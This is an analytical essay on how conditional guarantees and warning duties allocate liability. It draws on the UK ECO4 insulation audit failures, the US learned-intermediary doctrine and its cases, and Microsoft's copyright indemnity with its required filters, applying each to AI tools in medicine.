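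*Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported that 98 percent of the external insulation installations and 29 percent of the internal ones had major faults that needed repair. The faults affected between 22,000 and 23,000 homes with external insulation and between 9,000 and 13,000 with internal insulation, counting only work finished before 16 January 2025.

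In 6 percent of the homes with external insulation, the faults were an immediate danger to health or safety, for example because a gas boiler had too little ventilation. In another 92 percent, the faults would make the insulation less effective, often by letting in water. A major fault did not necessarily mean the wall was already damp. Only 1 percent of the external installations fully met the standard.

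The figures come from a random sample of homes that chartered surveyors visited between June and August 2025, 378 with external insulation and 380 with internal insulation. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Solid wall insulation installed under ECO4 and GBIS* (2025) gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 96 to 99 percent for the external rate and 25 to 34 percent for the internal rate.

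The main weakness of the sample is that most households are missing from it. The auditors tried to contact 3,798 homes and reached 1,186, of which 428 refused a visit. People with mold on their walls may have been more willing to let a surveyor in, but this can't account for the whole result. If external-insulation households took part at the same rate as the rest, about one in five, then about a fifth of the external installations would need major repairs even if every home the surveyors didn't see needed none. The true share is almost certainly higher, because some of the unseen homes would have needed major repairs too.

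Audit results also depend on the standard applied. The firms that certify installers did 4,703 audits of their own on external insulation and found major faults affecting performance in about half. That is a terrible result for a scheme that admitted only certified installers, but it is still lower than the surveyors' figure. The National Audit Office suggests that this is partly because the firms looked at the insulation by itself, while the surveyors judged how it worked with the whole house. An installer could fix the boards to the wall properly and still leave the house without enough ventilation.

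### Who checked whom

The British government relied on certificates and on several organizations that helped check the work, but there were problems with what each organization checked.

| Checker | What it checked | Why it missed the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofit coordinator, who manages the project | Each project, from the plan to completion | Often worked for the installer; the standard did not require site visits until a 2025 revision |
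| Certification body, which certifies installers | 3 to 7 percent of each installer's external wall jobs | Did not know how many jobs some installers had done |
| TrustMark, a nonprofit that runs the government-endorsed quality scheme | A sample of projects, judged against a whole-house standard | Had too few trained auditors, and lacked full data analysis until late 2024 |
| United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) | The certification bodies | Did not monitor installers |
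| Energy supplier, which paid for the work | Whether the installer was registered with TrustMark | Had no specific duty under the schemes to check quality |
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | Whether the installation was eligible | Had to rely on TrustMark for quality |

Only the coordinator was responsible for following every project, and the role was meant to be a check on the installer. But installers often hired the coordinators or employed them directly, so a coordinator who rejected too many jobs risked losing business. A hospital would have the same problem if it let an AI vendor choose and pay the doctors who review the output of the vendor's model.

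The certification bodies did have a reason to inspect, and a formula set how often. They audited installers with bad records more heavily than those with good records or no record. Installers could exploit this by holding certificates from several bodies, or by moving between them, so that no single body saw much of their history. UKAS also found that the certification bodies had records of fewer installations than TrustMark, possibly because installers had understated their work to avoid audits.

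Low audit rates can make bad work profitable. Suppose a certification body audits 4 percent of an installer's external wall jobs, faults are found only through audits, and fixing a bad wall costs the installer £10,000. The expected cost of doing a job badly is £400, so the installer gains from any shortcut that saves more than that. At a 7 percent audit rate, the expected cost is £700. The National Audit Office also raises the possibility that repairing the few walls auditors caught may have been cheaper than meeting the standard everywhere. In December 2024 the energy department asked for audits of 20 percent of ECO4 external wall installations, which would raise the expected cost to £2,000, but installers had already completed most of the work.

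According to the National Audit Office, certified installers may also have subcontracted work to people who were neither competent nor registered with TrustMark. In those cases, hiring a certified contractor would not have given homeowners the assurance they wanted.

The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records how two of the checkers explained themselves to the members of Parliament who examine public spending. TrustMark's chief executive, Simon Ayers, accepted that it had failed to recognize the risk of moving from single improvements to several at once. He said it had discussed its audit findings with officials at weekly meetings from late 2022, but that there were probably no minutes. Matt Gantley, chief executive of UKAS, said UKAS had fulfilled its role, and described a system with three tiers. Clive Betts, a member of the committee, replied, "It is all somebody else's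 fault." Gantley later apologized for the part UKAS had played.

This is close to the second prediction, that conditional guarantees mainly move blame around. The National Audit Office concluded that no organization had taken full responsibility for the quality of the work, and that each pointed to the others' shortcomings. Each could say it had done its own check or had relied on someone else's as the rules required.

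### The same certificates with a different client

Because the schemes required certificates, they can't show how uncertified installers would have done. But they can be compared with programs in which the government pays for insulation through grants to councils and social landlords, under the same TrustMark quality system. The energy department commissioned comparable audits of two of these programs and found major faults in 12 percent of the external wall insulation and 10 percent of the internal.

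The gap between 98 and 12 percent is far too large to be chance, so something other than certification must have made a great difference. One plausible explanation is the client. A housing association that insulates its own buildings has to deal with any resulting damp, and it can send someone to inspect the walls. An energy supplier needed installations that counted toward its legal target, and faulty ones counted too unless there was evidence of fraud. The department had also appointed an agent to oversee the grant programs, but not ECO4.

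Better clients may not explain the whole gap, since the buildings and contractors may also have differed and the grant sample contained only 188 wall installations. But the comparison suggests that a certificate is more useful when the person paying for the work cares about the result. For the clinic, this is a reason to find out who reads the review logs before asking who holds the certificate.

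The Installation Assurance Authority, which both certifies installers and provides guarantees, says that its own installers did much better than average. In *The IAA strengthens consumer protection with an increase in guarantee maxima* (2026), it reports a failure rate of around 12 percent, compared with 98 percent nationally, and says that it checks the suitability of every project before work starts. One would hope for a lower failure rate from a certifier that has to pay for failures. However, the figure is the organization's own, and it doesn't explain how it counted failures. If it used the narrower kind of audit, the right comparison is with the certification bodies' overall rate of about half, which is still much higher.

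### What the guarantees covered

The installer was liable for the full cost of correcting bad work. A separate provider approved by TrustMark also guaranteed the work, generally for up to £20,000. According to *Energy Company Obligation* (McCluskey, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, this guarantee should apply when the installer has stopped trading or, in some cases, fails to fix the problem.

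Neither layer came from the company that made the insulation. Manufacturers have no role in the National Audit Office's account of who was responsible for quality. A manufacturer that had to pay for failed walls would have received claims from customers of many different installers, and might have noticed which installers' work failed most often and stopped supplying them. The guarantee providers were less likely to notice, because households were supposed to go to the installer first as long as it was still in business. A provider could therefore have guaranteed thousands of defective walls and received few claims.

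The arrangement partly followed the theory of residual liability by leaving losses with the installer, whose care was the hardest to check. But the theory assumes that whoever bears the losses will still exist to pay them. Of the 194 registered businesses with outstanding repairs, 27 had left TrustMark's register by the end of August 2025. TrustMark warned that some directors might close their companies to escape their liabilities and then start new ones. A small AI developer could do the same, so a clinic that relies on a developer's guarantee should ask who would pay if the developer closed.

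The guarantee's £20,000 limit was also a problem. TrustMark estimated that most external walls would cost between £5,000 and £18,000 to repair if the work was done before serious damage occurred. The limit covers that, but not the worst case TrustMark had seen, in which damp, mold and rot raised the bill above £250,000. A household that has to wait for its repair can therefore end up with a bill above the limit.

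The energy department had no estimate of the total. Applying TrustMark's range to the roughly 22,800 affected homes with external insulation gives about £114 million to £410 million. Insurers can cover a sum that size if claims arrive independently, but these failures had common causes and were discovered together, as errors from a faulty model update would be. In January 2026 the Public Accounts Committee doubted that installers and guarantee providers could handle the likely number of claims, according to Inside Housing's *Victims of faulty insulation installed through government schemes could face unaffordable repair*.

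The total paid out under the guarantees is unclear. The department, Ofgem and TrustMark did not have full details even of the guarantees that existed. By mid-September 2025, 2,934 homes with major faults had received complete repairs, less than a tenth of the estimated total, but that count doesn't separate walls that installers fixed from walls that guarantee providers paid for. Repairs were also slow, with 225 of 388 installers missing the 12-week target on more than 1,500 projects between them.

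Installers who did bad work could lose their certificates, and 38 had lost them by the end of January 2025. By September, 21 of the 38 had their certificates back. They had repaired the faults found in the first audits, but those audits took place before anyone knew how common the faults were.

Households whose installer had never arranged a valid guarantee fared worst. They lost their cover because the installer had broken the condition. They could hardly have prevented this, since they had not chosen the rules and lacked the expertise to judge the work. People whose losses exceeded the repair limit, or whose guarantee provider refused to pay, had to rely on an ombudsman or the courts.

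### Repairs and investigations in 2026

The Public Accounts Committee's own report, published in January 2026, put the number of defective homes at more than 30,000. The committee took the unusual step of recommending that the government refer the matter to the Serious Fraud Office, as Specification Online's *Abject failure of govt insulation scheme leaves households financially exposed, MPs warn* (2026) reported. It also said that the government should not fund more wall insulation unless someone independent supervised and checked every project, according to Stone in *Government urged to learn lessons from 'doomed' Tory insulation scheme*.

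The department rejected checks on every installation, citing rates of non-compliance. The committee found this hard to accept given the 98 percent figure and wrote again in May, as summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Energy Security* (2026). Brearley, the department's most senior official, replied in *PAC Report on Energy Efficiency Installations* (2026) that new wall insulation under the two schemes had almost stopped, so the department was concentrating on work already done. It now offers a free audit to every household with external insulation. Households with internal insulation have to call a helpline first, and TrustMark then decides whether they need an audit.

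Checking every wall would cost more than checking one in 25, and whether it is worth the money depends on how often the work is bad. At a fault rate of 98 percent, an inspector would find a serious problem on nearly every visit. At the grant programs' 12 percent, an inspector would find none on about seven visits in eight, and a random sample with real penalties might work nearly as well as checking every wall. The department's argument is reasonable for the newer programs, provided the department keeps measuring the rate. It would have been a poor argument for ECO4, because nobody had a proper estimate of the rate until August 2025, in the scheme's fourth year.

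The committee had also complained that vulnerable people were having to sort out the problem themselves. Brearley conceded that the system relies on consumers to take action, and described visits to mosques, churches and temples, door-knocking in five cities and towns, and advertising on community radio. More people booked audits as a result. That officials have to go door to door to find people whom a guarantee might cover suggests that it is of limited use to people who don't know their wall is faulty.

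*Government to beef up consumer protection following botched energy efficiency works* (Walmsley, 2026) describes further help that the government announced in June 2026. The Installation Assurance Authority would raise the limit on its existing guarantees for wall insulation under the two schemes to £25,000. It said it was the only provider to do so, which leaves other providers' customers with the old limit. The National Energy Foundation, a charity, would arrange repairs for households that the original design had left with nothing because their installer had closed and their guarantee was missing, fraudulent or cancelled. The government also proposed a public register of approved installers, a single advice service, and powers to ban bad installers from its schemes.

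Some of the faulty work may have been fraud. On 22 April 2026 the Serious Fraud Office announced an investigation of three companies that had worked on ECO4 contracts, and reported four arrests (*Warmfront Team Ltd, JJ Crump, and South Coast Insulation Services*, 2026). It suspects the three companies of taking at least £44 million from energy companies by claiming for jobs on which they had done little or no work (*SFO launch appeal into suspected home heating & insulation fraud*). No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the system's checks did not establish that the work existed, which is a more basic failure than misjudging its quality.

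By June the department's program had contacted 10,000 households and arranged more than 5,000 audits, but campaigners were unimpressed. The Pensive Quill's *Failed Government Retrofit Scheme Is 'The Next Post Office Scandal'* (2026) reports on a September conference where Imogen Thomas of Fuel Poverty Action said that some people had gone four winters without heating and could not get insurance policies to pay out. Thomas also described contractors faking signatures on documents. A developer that accepts a signature as proof that a doctor reviewed a summary relies on the same kind of evidence.

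## Prescription drugs and devices: the learned-intermediary doctrine

Under the *learned-intermediary doctrine*, which nearly every American state follows in some form, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who is the learned intermediary. The maker doesn't need a signature or any other proof that the doctor passed on the warnings. Courts apply the same rule to many medical devices.

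The doctrine is part of tort law, so it applies without a contract or a promise to pay. But like a conditional guarantee, it gives the maker and the professional separate tasks and affects who pays when either fails. AI developers have a direct interest in it because much of the AI now used in medicine reaches patients through a doctor.

### Who has to warn whom

Groban (2024), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, restated the rule that the maker must warn doctors about every non-negligible risk the medical community doesn't already know about. The doctor must then tell the patient what they need to know to make an informed choice. The patient can sue the maker if its warning was inadequate, but can sue only the doctor if the warning was adequate and the doctor didn't pass it on.

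Suppose a drug causes kidney failure in one patient in 500. If the label omits this risk, the maker may have to pay. If the label mentions it but the doctor doesn't, the doctor may have to pay. If the doctor explains the risk and the patient takes the drug and has kidney failure, the patient generally recovers nothing. Under manufacturer residual liability, which Guerra and colleagues propose for robots, the maker would bear that last loss. The usual argument for leaving the loss with the patient is that they accepted the risk in return for the treatment. That argument is weaker when the harm comes from an error in AI software that the patient may never have heard of.

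Later courts trace the doctrine to *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish*, a 1966 decision by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case concerned chloroquine, a malaria drug that Sterling also sold for arthritis and that damaged some patients' eyes. The doctrine now mostly protects manufacturers, but Sterling lost that case, according to *Krug v. Sterling Drug*, a later decision about the same drug. The judge in *Yarrow v. Sterling Drug* summarized the Eighth Circuit as holding that a manufacturer must make reasonable efforts to warn the medical profession even about side effects that only unusually sensitive patients suffer.

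Groban gives several reasons for the rule. Doctors can weigh a drug's risks and benefits for a particular patient, and patients depend on them to do so. Patients who received the maker's technical warnings directly could not evaluate them, and some might refuse lifesaving treatment.

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, included the rule in section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). That section requires the maker to give reasonable warnings to the doctors and other health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. The maker must warn the patient if it knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be able to do so. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because people disagree about whether doctors can do much to reduce the risk of errors by a model they can't inspect.

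The doctrine covers only warnings, so it gives a maker no defense to a claim that the product's design was defective or that the factory contaminated a batch. The developer of a tool that omits one allergy in ten would still have to defend the tool's design, however clearly it had warned doctors to check.

### When the doctor is missing or the maker goes around them

The clearest exception covers patients who never see a doctor. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a baby developed polio after a nurse at a public clinic gave her an oral vaccine, and a federal appeals court held the maker liable because no warning had reached her parents. The maker couldn't rely on a doctor's judgment because no doctor had considered whether the vaccine was right for that child.

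The New Jersey Supreme Court added an exception for advertising in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999). Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin, directly to women. The court held that a maker that advertises to patients also has to warn them, although it would presume that a warning that complied with federal rules was adequate. Few other courts have followed this decision.

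West Virginia's highest court went further in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007) and refused to adopt the doctrine, partly because drug advertising had changed how patients choose medicines. The state's legislature reversed that result in 2016 with a statute that lets makers meet their duty by warning health-care providers.

### Would a better warning have changed anything?

A patient who shows that the maker's warning was inadequate must also prove that a better one would have prevented the injury. Michelle Himes received electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression after at least nine drugs had failed. She said she had been warned only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and severe amnesia. She sued Somatics, which made the device, for failing to warn her doctor about those risks.

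Somatics argued that a stronger warning would have made no difference, because the patient's doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. A federal trial court agreed and ended the case. The federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court whether only the doctor's decision mattered.

Groban answered that the patient's decision counts too. A patient can win by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it. That is a demanding test when the treatment is a last resort for someone who is suicidal. Boranian, who writes for defense lawyers, thinks this changes how causation is proved but not the basic rule, and reports that plaintiffs have already tried to stretch it.

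This requirement resembles the causal-link rule in a conditional guarantee, but it protects the defendant rather than the claimant. The rule in the clinic's guarantee stops the developer from refusing to pay because of a late usage report, while this requirement stops a patient from recovering damages for a missing warning that nobody would have acted on.

Somatics also claimed that the doctor had never read any of the material it sent him. If a doctor ignores all warnings, a better one arguably could not have helped, and the maker would escape liability for a bad warning. Groban declined to decide whether a maker can use this defense. The question could matter in many cases about AI tools, because a developer could defend a poor warning by showing that doctors clicked past every notice on the screen.

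Patients harmed by an AI summary might also gain little from the *Himes* decision. A clinic may never ask patients whether software may summarize their files, so they may have no chance to refuse, as they could with electroconvulsive therapy. A patient without that choice has to show that the doctor would have acted differently, for example by checking the allergy list after reading that the tool often left allergies out.

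### A surgeon's first unsupervised operation with a robot

Warning the doctor may not be enough when a hospital buys the product and decides who may use it. The Washington Supreme Court considered such a case in 2017, *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* Harrison Medical Center had bought a da Vinci surgical robot from Intuitive Surgical (Owens, 2017). One of its surgeons, Scott Bildsten, had 15 years of experience and had removed between 80 and 100 prostates by open surgery. He had done two prostate removals with the robot, both supervised by an experienced user.

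Intuitive's training required two procedures, and Harrison allowed its surgeons to operate alone after completing them. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified at trial that surgeons do not become confident with the robot until they have done 150 to 250 procedures.

Bildsten's first unsupervised patient, in September 2008, was Fred Taylor, who had prostate cancer. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose simple cases at this stage, and its training and manual included three warnings that applied to Taylor:

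| Intuitive's warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| Choose patients with a body mass index below 30 | Taylor's was 39 |
| Avoid patients who have had lower abdominal surgery | Taylor had had three such operations |
| Tilt the patient steeply, head down | Bildsten did not, because of Taylor's weight |

During the operation, Bildsten found a tear in the wall of Taylor's rectum. He switched to open surgery, and another surgeon repaired the tear. Taylor suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection, became incontinent, and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

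Taylor had sued Bildsten and another doctor, their practice, the hospital and Intuitive. All but Intuitive settled before trial. Taylor's widow continued the case against the company, and only the claim that it had failed to give adequate warnings reached the jury. One of Intuitive's experts testified that Bildsten had been negligent. The jury found for Intuitive, concluding that it had not been negligent in warning Bildsten.

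The Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The state's product liability statute requires adequate warnings "with the product", and the hospital was the buyer. Owens reasoned that the doctor is a gatekeeper between the maker and the patient, but the hospital controls doctors' access to the robot and needs to know its risks to decide how much practice to require. The opinion compares Intuitive to an airplane maker, which would not give the manual only to the pilots.

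The court also made such claims easier to win by applying strict liability to the adequacy of the warnings. But it agreed that the jury could consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a *superseding cause*, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. A jury at a second trial could therefore find that Intuitive should have warned the hospital and still award nothing, because the surgeon had ignored such specific advice.

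Justice Madsen dissented. She agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but thought that only the hospital could sue over the failure to give one. Taylor's widow had already settled her claim about the hospital's decision to let Bildsten operate, and Madsen thought she was now trying to recover from Intuitive for the same failure. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The state's hospital association had also sided with Intuitive, presumably because better warnings would leave hospitals with fewer excuses. It argued that hospitals are not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have.

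The majority's argument is persuasive on safety grounds. A surgeon keen to use a new robot may decide that a patient is close enough to the guidelines. A hospital can set a rule in advance that the surgeon can't waive, such as ten supervised operations or no obese patients in the first 20. It is uncertain whether Harrison would have set such a rule, since it had adopted the same minimum as Intuitive's own training.

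A hospital has similar control over who uses an AI tool and with what training. A developer that puts its warnings only on the doctor's screen would take the same risk as Intuitive. Warning only the hospital may be a more common mistake with software, since the hospital negotiates the purchase and may file the documentation where no doctor sees it. It is safest for the developer to warn both. The hospital needs error rates and known weaknesses before it buys, and the doctor, while reading the summary, needs a reminder of what to check.

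### Selling something dangerous to an expert

Outside medicine, a supplier that wants to rely on its customer to warn others usually has more to prove. The leading California case is the state Supreme Court's decision in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). In the 1970s Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Traces of the crocidolite ended up in cement pipe, sold without a warning, that William Webb handled as a warehouseman and truck driver. In 2011 doctors diagnosed Webb with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer.

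The jury blamed Johns-Manville for 49 percent of the harm, Special Electric for 18 percent and others for the rest. The trial judge then ruled that Special Electric was not liable. The company had argued that it didn't need to warn a buyer that already knew so much about asbestos.

The California Supreme Court disagreed and adopted a two-part test, and the supplier has to prove both parts. First, the supplier must have either warned the buyer adequately or known that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. Second, it must have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product.

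Special Electric's evidence was weak on each part of the defense. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but no evidence established that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types, and one of Special Electric's salesmen had told customers that crocidolite was safer. No evidence showed that Special Electric had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. The jury could also have found such reliance unreasonable, because a former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s.

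Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on a buyer to warn users depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could warn users itself. The buyer's incentives also matter, since a manufacturer that buys an ingredient may not disclose its danger if a warning would hurt sales. The court contrasted the asbestos case with an earlier one about ski bindings that didn't work with certain boots. The binding maker had told a rental shop how to spot and treat those boots and had no effective way to reach individual skiers, so relying on the shop was reasonable.

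Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but wanted a stricter first part. She would let a supplier skip the warning only if it knew the buyer was actually aware of the danger, because warning a direct customer is almost no burden. She also doubted that raw-material suppliers have as much difficulty reaching users as the majority thought, given two decades of advances in information technology.

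The two doctrines treat a careless intermediary differently:

| | Drug or device maker and doctor | Supplier and expert buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The maker, if its warning was inadequate and a better one would have prevented the injury | The supplier, for harm from a missing warning, unless it proves reasonable reliance |
| What the other party must do | Weigh the risks and tell the patient about the important ones | Warn the people who will encounter the product |
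| Who checks | Nobody on the maker's behalf, though a hospital may control who uses a device | The supplier, as far as a reasonable supplier would |
| If the other party fails | A maker that warned adequately is still protected | The supplier loses its defense if it should have seen the failure coming |
| What an injured outsider can recover | Damages from the doctor, or from the maker for a bad warning or a defect | Damages from the buyer, and from the supplier if its defense fails |

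### A developer that knows nobody is checking

Suppose the developer of the clinic's summarizing tool warns every customer that summaries sometimes omit allergies and that a clinician must check each summary against the file. The developer can see in its logs that doctors at one clinic sign most summaries within four seconds. It does nothing, and the patient with the penicillin allergy is admitted to intensive care.

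Under the reasoning in *Webb*, the warning to the clinic satisfies the first part of the test, but the developer would probably fail the second. A missing allergy can kill a patient, and the logs gave the developer good reason to think that nobody was checking. The court said that a supplier "cannot reasonably ignore known facts" that reveal a substantial risk that the buyer will fail to warn. Unlike an asbestos broker, the developer could also have addressed the problem, either by telling the clinic's managers or by changing the software so that doctors had to open the allergy list before signing.

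The developer also could not protect itself by refusing to look at the logs, because the test covers what a reasonable supplier would have known. A conditional guarantee could adopt the same rule, so that the developer could not use a breach as grounds to refuse a claim if it noticed the breach and didn't report it, or should have noticed it.

*Webb* doesn't fit this case neatly, because its test is about passing on warnings, and the clinic's task is to check summaries, which is closer to using the product safely. A court might also apply the learned-intermediary doctrine instead, because a doctor is involved. The developer would then have a stronger defense, since a maker that properly warned the doctor is not responsible for the doctor's failure to act. The patient could reply that under section 6(d) the developer had reason to know that the doctors weren't in a position to reduce the risk.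 That would be plausible if the clinic's schedule left them four seconds per summary, but less so if they had enough time and didn't use it. *Webb* fits more naturally where no doctor is involved, such as when a developer supplies a model to a bank or a landlord.

Losing the defense might also cost the developer too little to change its behavior. The jury in *Webb* assigned Special Electric 18 percent of the fault. A developer assigned the same share of a $400,000 award would owe $72,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. In the earlier example with a $2,000 fix and a $100,000 error, a developer whose customer never reviews the summaries would have to bear at least 40 percent of the loss for the fix to pay for itself. Telling the clinic about the four-second reviews would cost much less than the fix, so even a small share of liability might persuade the developer to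 do it.

### AI behind the doctor and AI in front of the patient

American courts have often used the doctor's role to protect software makers, even outside failure-to-warn claims. A chapter in Solaiman and Cohen's *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) explains that most courts have hesitated to apply product liability to health-care software because the software only makes recommendations and a physician decides. The *HeartWise* court reasoned similarly, relying on the terms of the developer's license. This protection goes further than the learned-intermediary doctrine, under which a drug maker must still adequately warn the doctor.

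The chapter also gives an example where a warning would be useful. A model trained mainly on data from white patients recommends the wrong dose of a cancer drug for a Black patient. If the label didn't include a warning that the model may be unreliable for such patients, the patient could claim a failure to warn. A doctor who knew about the problem could have ignored the recommendation. The patient might also claim a design defect, arguing that a model with this flaw should never have been sold, and a warning to doctors would not settle that claim.

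Federal law can block both claims. A 2008 Supreme Court decision largely protects makers from state lawsuits over the safety of devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review, premarket approval. Only three AI devices had received this approval by 2024, according to the chapter. Almost all the others had gone through a lighter process that gives makers little such protection.

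In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) distinguish AI that advises clinicians from AI that advises patients directly. They think the doctrine may still protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims when a hospital's record system flags a drug interaction and a doctor decides what to do. When a chatbot tells a patient that two drugs are safe together, the protection disappears because there is no intermediary. In one study they cite, ChatGPT reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the blood-pressure drug verapamil, a combination that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

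In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults that Etkin and Joralemon cite, 21.5 percent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medications because of it. The law is unsettled on what kind of liability developers face when such information causes harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product in a design defect claim, despite disclaimers in the terms of service. The case involved a companion chatbot, not a medical one, and it settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review the ruling.

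Developers of tools that patients use directly therefore need other defenses. Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, suggests causation may be the strongest, because the developer can point to the patient's existing illness, other sources of information, or failure to see a doctor. She is less confident about disclaimers. If a tool reads medical records, analyzes symptoms and suggests whether to seek care, a statement that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" may not be enough.

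Chatbots may also create work for doctors who never chose to use them. Etkin and Joralemon argue that if courts come to see chatbot advice as a foreseeable influence on patients, a doctor who doesn't ask about it could be committing malpractice. They recommend briefly asking patients about chatbot use at intake. They cite a survey of nearly 1,700 physicians in which 29 percent said no patient had ever told them about using AI. Asking takes little time and could prevent harm, but it would also make doctors partly responsible for catching the errors of a product that someone else sold to their patients.

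### Can a doctor evaluate the model?

Defense lawyers generally want to keep the doctrine as AI spreads. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) argues that drug makers should continue to rely on it when doctors use AI, since doctors still know more about medicines than patients do. It considers the case for the doctrine stronger when the doctor and the AI make the same recommendation, and suggests that AI acting alone might count as a learned intermediary. This argument is about drug makers, who would benefit if AI helped doctors notice their warnings. The doctrine is harder to defend for AI developers, because the doctor would have to understand the risks of the AI itself. Agreement between the doctor and the AI also adds little support if the doctor saw the AI's answer first.

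Critics reply that doctors don't know enough to be relied on. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, point out that users who can't tell why a model made a recommendation may find it difficult or impossible to spot its errors. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on AI misdiagnosis, argues that the developer is better placed than the doctor to detect when a language model has invented convincing evidence. *Beyond Automation* adds that meaningful oversight can depend on technical and organizational arrangements that an individual clinician doesn't control. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that injured patients will go uncompensated if courts put too much trust in physicians' expertise and in federal review of devices.

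The critics are right about some tools but not all. A doctor doesn't need to understand a language model to notice that a summary omits an allergy listed in the file. The doctor needs the file, a warning that such omissions happen, and enough time to look. But when a model reports a 7 percent risk of cancer from patterns in a scan that no radiologist can see, the doctor can compare the figure with other evidence but can't check the reasoning. A warning that the model is sometimes wrong doesn't help the doctor identify which results are wrong.

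For a tool of the second kind, section 6(d) might require the developer to warn the patient, because the doctor can't reduce the risk. But the patient is even less able than the doctor to judge the figure. A warning could at most help the patient decide whether to have the scan read by software or ask for another test. If neither the doctor nor the patient can catch the error, the patient's better claim is that the model's design was defective. The developer's warnings to the doctor would not defeat that claim.

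## Microsoft's copyright commitment: an AI indemnity with required safeguards

Microsoft offers many of its business customers a conditional guarantee much like the one in the invented clinic example, except that it covers copyright claims instead of injuries. A language model can reproduce passages from its training data, and a customer that publishes such a passage may infringe someone's copyright without knowing it. Microsoft promises to defend the customer if the copyright owner sues, and to pay any judgment or settlement, as long as the customer kept certain safeguards in place. OpenAI trained many of the models involved, but Microsoft has the developer's role here because it supplies the models and makes the promise.

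### How the promise acquired its conditions

Microsoft (2023) announced the promise on 7 September and put it into effect on 1 October. At first it covered only paid versions of the company's Copilots, AI assistants for tasks such as writing documents and programming. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Smith and Nowbar wrote that Microsoft made the promise because customers were paying for the Copilots, so any legal trouble from using them should be Microsoft's problem, and because it was Microsoft's job to address authors' concerns. Smith and Nowbar also expected the promise to change behavior, because customers had to use the built-in filters to qualify.

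In November 2023 Microsoft renamed the promise the Customer Copyright Commitment and extended it to the Azure OpenAI Service. Businesses use this service to build their own applications on OpenAI's models, and they can adjust filters and instructions that are fixed in most Copilots. Microsoft therefore published a list of safeguards that these customers had to keep in place.

The terms have changed several times since. In June 2026 Microsoft deleted a clause that named Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, as a covered product. Microsoft's notes on the update didn't mention the deletion, according to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), a monthly review by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. Customers kept their cover because Copilot Studio was still on the separate list of safeguards, but the main terms alone no longer showed this. SAMexpert reported that in August Microsoft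 reworded the main clause to require the listed safeguards for every covered product with adjustable safety settings. On 15 November Microsoft also clarified its rules on responsible use of its AI services, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026).

### What the customer must do

The August terms set five conditions, all of which must hold. The customer must not have disabled or evaded the product's safety systems, must have had the rights to whatever it put into the model, and must not have used the output in a way that it knew or should have known was likely to infringe. The claim can't be about trademarks. A customer whose product has adjustable safety settings must also have adopted every safeguard on the separate list.

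Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out these safeguards. For Azure OpenAI, they depend on whether the customer's application writes text or code:

| Safeguard | Writing tool | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright | Required | Required |
| Tests for copied material, with a report that the customer keeps | Required | Required |
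| Filter that detects protected material in the output | Must block | May block or annotate; if it annotates, the customer must comply with any license it cites |
| Filter that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions | Must block | Must block |

When the protected-material filter is set to block, the service withholds any output the filter flags. When it is set to annotate, the service delivers the flagged output with a label and lets the customer decide what to do. Annotation makes sense for code because programmers can often legally use other people's code if they follow its license. A passage from a novel seldom comes with such a license, which is presumably why writing tools have to block.

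Customers can also choose an *asynchronous* filter, which avoids delay by letting output reach the user before the check is complete. Microsoft does not cover text that this filter flags afterward. It covers code flagged afterward only if the customer complies with the cited license.

Microsoft's list of required safeguards doesn't include human review before publication. Most of the conditions, such as the filter settings and the written instruction, are easy to check, but the tests are not. Microsoft asks customers to address "significant ongoing reproduction" of other people's material but sets no threshold for passing. A customer could satisfy the condition with easy tests, or run hard ones and then argue with Microsoft about what counts as significant.

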